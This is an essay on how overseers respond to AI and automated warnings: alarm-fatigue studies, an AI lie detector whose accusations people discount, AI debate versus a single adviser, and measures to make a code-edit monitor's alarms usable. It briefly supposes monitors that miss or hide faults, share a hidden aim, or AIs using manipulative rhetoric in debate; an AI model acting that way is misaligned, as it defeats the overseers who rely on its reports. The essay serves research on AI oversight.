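Responding slowly to alarms can be sensible. Nurses filmed in a children's hospital took more than ten minutes on average to respond to an alarm, according to PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). But only about 0.5% of the alarms needed action, and the delays endangered none of the 100 patients, HealthDay reported. The lead author, Christopher Bonafide, said the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. With so few serious alarms, though,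 the study could easily have missed a rare disaster.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. Participants did several tasks at once, including a quality check supported by an alarm. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants had no way to check them, most participants ignored a significant number of alarms.

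Some people respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe are true, a habit called probability matching. If 70% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 70% of them makes the right choice 58% of the time, while a person who responds to all of them is right 70% of the time. If the software engineer matched, they would investigate 9% of alarms and ignore 91% of the faults the monitor had caught.

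An alarm can leave people worse off than having none. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for faults. Some had no alarm, and the others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The alarm prone to false alarms went off for all 40 faults, but also 32 times when there was no fault.

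| Alarm | Time to respond to a real fault (seconds) | Ability to tell faults from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |

The response times for the three alarms cover only faults that triggered them. Students with the alarm prone to false alarms eventually accepted 93% of its true alarms, so they had not stopped believing it. They also accepted 35% of its false alarms. They were slower than students with no alarm, apparently because they spent time double-checking. The groups had only about eight students each, and all the students could see the gauge themselves. An engineer who can't read every log would lose more by working without a monitor.

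False alarms do not always make people less likely to comply with warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different false-alarm rates.

People can also rely on automation too much, which *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes as a recognised source of bad outcomes. Reducing false alarms could make this worse if people come to assume that a situation is safe whenever the system gives no warning.

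### When an AI accuses someone of lying

An AI's confidence does not necessarily make its accusations more convincing. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten statements about events such as operations and car accidents. Half the statements were lies. Each statement came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

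Participants answered on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). When the more accurate detector labeled a statement a lie, their answers were 17 points closer to the truthful end than its verdict, but when it labeled a statement true, they were only about 3 points closer to the lying end. The gap for statements labeled lies grew with the detector's confidence.

If participants were only being cautious, their answers would always be further from the detector's confident verdicts than from its hesitant ones. But when the detector called statements true, the gap between its verdicts and participants' answers didn't grow with its confidence, so caution can't be the whole explanation. Participants who thought they were better judges than the AI also departed further from its verdicts.

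Participants' doubts made them less accurate. The accurate detector alone scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen lie 90% of the time. Participants who saw its verdicts did so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The experiment had no group without an AI, but earlier research has found that people detect lies at about chance, so the verdicts probably still helped. Participants seem to have discounted the verdicts rather than reacted against them.

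Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest because lies are rare and false accusations do social harm. As with the monitor's alarms, accusations are less reliable when lies are rare. If only 5% of statements were lies, a detector that was right 89% of the time about both lies and true statements would be correct in just 30% of its accusations. Participants may have carried a sensible everyday assumption of honesty into an experiment where lies were unusually common.

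### One AI adviser or two opponents

An overseer can also listen to two AIs argue opposite sides. Researchers hope such debates will help people supervise systems that know more than they do, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim. In the other half, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but barely changed after hearing from a single copy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

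The flat result for single advisers conceals two large effects, which the published counts make it possible to separate.

| Single adviser's position | Judges who were right before | Judges who were right after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

A truthful adviser helped judges a great deal, so suspicion did not make its arguments backfire on average. But judges also accepted many false arguments. Among those who started with the right answer, only 49.3% kept it after a wrong adviser argued against them. By a rough calculation from these figures, a single adviser would work better than a debate if it argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when overseers seriously doubt the adviser.

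In experiments with 507 people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on less familiar scientific topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. However, the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may only reflect an unlucky start. After the sessions, the debate group was 9 percentage points more accurate than the single-adviser group, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

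Debate is also vulnerable to manipulative rhetoric, which matters for warnings. In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that such rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, whether that side's claim was true or false (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

### Making a warning usable

The software company could support its monitor's alarms in several ways, some of which researchers have tested with people.

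| Measure | Evidence from people in these experiments |
|---|---|
| Attach the raw evidence | Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the data |
| Let the engineer reproduce the finding | Only indirect, from the same experiments |
| Score past alarms | Loconte and colleagues found that people followed a more accurate detector more closely |
| Use separately built monitors | None |
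| Fix in advance what an alarm triggers | None |

In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, raw evidence helped even when checking it took more effort, although adding another task affected the result. But raw evidence helps only if people can interpret it. Loconte and colleagues' participants could read each full statement and still did worse than the accurate detector alone. The monitor should therefore attach the few log lines that show the fault, rather than the whole log.

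More explanation can also produce more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI overseers, not people, on equal numbers of correct and flawed items. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Providing the record is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one item in 1,000 were flawed, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

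The engineer could go further than reading the evidence and try to reproduce the finding, by running the edited program on a test copy of the company's data to see whether it deletes anything. The result would not depend on the monitor's honesty.

A record of past alarms should show how many were right and how many faults the monitor missed. Missed faults are harder to count, because finding them requires someone to check unflagged edits. In a related study, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) told some people, but not others, how the false-alarm rate of a sonar mine detector had changed. The monitor could also show how likely each alarm is to be right. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, tested such graded alarms in two studies, together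 with access to information for checking them.

Separately built monitors are valuable because they are less likely to share mistakes or a hidden aim. The debates do not test this, since both sides used the same model. Independent human judgements may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

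The company can keep tired engineers from dismissing alarms out of habit by deciding in advance what an alarm triggers. It could pause every flagged edit until someone checks it, which in the earlier example would mean 999 needless pauses to stop 99 faults. For a more disruptive response, such as shutting down a service, it could require a second monitor to flag the edit too. Neither rule catches faults that the monitors miss or hide, so engineers should also check a random sample of unflagged edits.
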